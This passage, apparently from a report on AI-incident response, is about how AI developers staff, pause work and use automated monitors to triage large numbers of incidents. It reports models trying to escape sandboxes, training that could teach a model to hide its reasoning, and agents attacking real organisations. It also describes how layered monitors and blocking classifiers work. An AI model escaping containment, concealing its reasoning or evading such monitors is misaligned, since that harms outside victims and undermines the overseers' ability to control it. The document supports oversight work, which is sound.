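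OpenAI struggled with this backlog during the September pause. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive, as admitting that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked. Staff were working through "petabytes of agent activity logs" (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) while also dealing with the affected organisations. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes a statement in which Altman said the company was prioritising by severity and "adding resources".

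Ranking cases by severity spreads out the work much as a pause does, because minor cases wait until the serious ones are finished. But somebody still has to look at every case first, and one that seems minor may turn out to be part of something larger. Adding people halfway through is harder. OpenAI has not said whom it added, but anyone without accounts or training would have taken up the time of colleagues who were already busy.

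Pausing work can make it easier to borrow staff from research. A researcher whose run has stopped has less to do, so the manager has less reason to refuse to lend them. Anthropic benefited from this when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April. While the quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the underlying software, the people who had built the environments tested and repaired them. They knew their own tasks, so they needed little training. The freeze also kept new environments out of the review queue.

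Another reason for the freeze was that Anthropic had found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised a model for its written reasoning, which could teach the model to hide what it was doing. Staff traced this to several configuration errors and found other faults in code that had built up over time. They could have fixed each error while training continued, but rebuilding the whole system would have been much harder with dozens of teams still changing it.

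The main drawback of a pause is delay. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The company said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

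Restarting takes staff time too. OpenAI examined each research workload separately to decide whether it could safely resume. Some needed further changes, and a significant number involving its Astra model were still paused in mid-August. The company moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which was sensible because pausing safety research too may delay the repairs the company is waiting for.

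A broad pause can leave responders without their best tools. OpenAI's September order covered nearly all tool use by its most capable models, which on its face would have included using them to search logs. A company should decide in advance which models its investigators may keep using and how to isolate those models.

### Automated review and testing

Software can do some of the work. In OpenAI's monitoring system, simple detectors first inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of one). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The system pages people only for the most serious alerts.

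This saves staff time but uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI puts the figure at roughly 20 per cent of the computing power that the monitored models use to produce their output. Investigating an attack can also be expensive. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports outside experts' estimate that OpenAI had spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face hack. The same money would pay 12 to 46 people for a year at $320,000 each, the bottom of Anthropic's advertised range for red-team researchers, but they couldn't have read the logs nearly as fast.

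People still have to judge the cases that the software flags, and there can be many. Mills explains that Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small rate of misbehaviour produces tens of thousands of incidents. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs in one set of tests. Anthropic had designed those tests so that the model could finish the task only by escaping, and the rate in ordinary use should therefore be lower. But at 1.5 per cent, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts, and reviewing each for half an hour would take 1,500 hours.

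False alarms add to the queue. If a monitor had wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review, reviewers would have had about 1,410 false alarms to clear, or 235 for each of the six runs that mattered. At half an hour each, this would take 705 hours, nearly a week's work for 18 people. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would cut this to about 70 hours, a week's work for two. Improving the monitor could therefore save more labour than another dozen reservists could supply in a week, as long as it didn't start missing real cases.

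In spring 2026, Anthropic's software reviewed every training environment before and during a run, but the people judging its flags could not keep up. After the July incidents, the company paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks and built a new monitor for them. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed paused until people could check them by hand. A few more qualified reviewers would shorten a pause like this.

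Some monitors also intervene before alerting anyone. Anthropic's new classifier for cybersecurity evaluations looks for models that aggressively probe their test environment, try to escape from it or unexpectedly gain internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Staff still have to investigate a blocked attempt, but they don't have to rebuild a server or notify a victim, so the incident should take far fewer hours.

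Automated red teaming also gives a unit extra capacity, because routine testing can continue while its people are busy. Anthropic's tool for attacking its biological-weapons filters, for example, finished in a day or two. The company also uses unreleased models to attack the software that isolates its tests, and OpenAI does the same with its sandboxes. If such tools did half the routine work in the example, the core staff would put off 240 hours of it during an incident instead of 480.

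These tests need supervision because a model that escapes may cause the next incident. Anthropic asks its evaluation partners to let a model try to break out, without internet access and under close human supervision, before they begin a cybersecurity evaluation. It also wants the model to stop and report if it succeeds. Someone then has to confirm and repair each flaw. In October METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, and every such discovery adds to the engineers' work before it makes the systems safer. A company that runs automated attacks during a surge should be prepared to leave minor findings until later.

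If automated review did half of the example's incident work, people would still have 1,500 hours of work to do. To finish in three weeks, the core would need six trained reservists. If a pause gave them six weeks instead, the work would take 250 hours a week, and the core could do it alone. But this would be the hardest work, deciding whether a leaked answer is dangerous or whether an agent knew it was attacking a real company. The core's eight members are unlikely to have all the necessary expertise, so they would still want a biologist or an alignment researcher on the reserve list, even if they needed that person for only a day.
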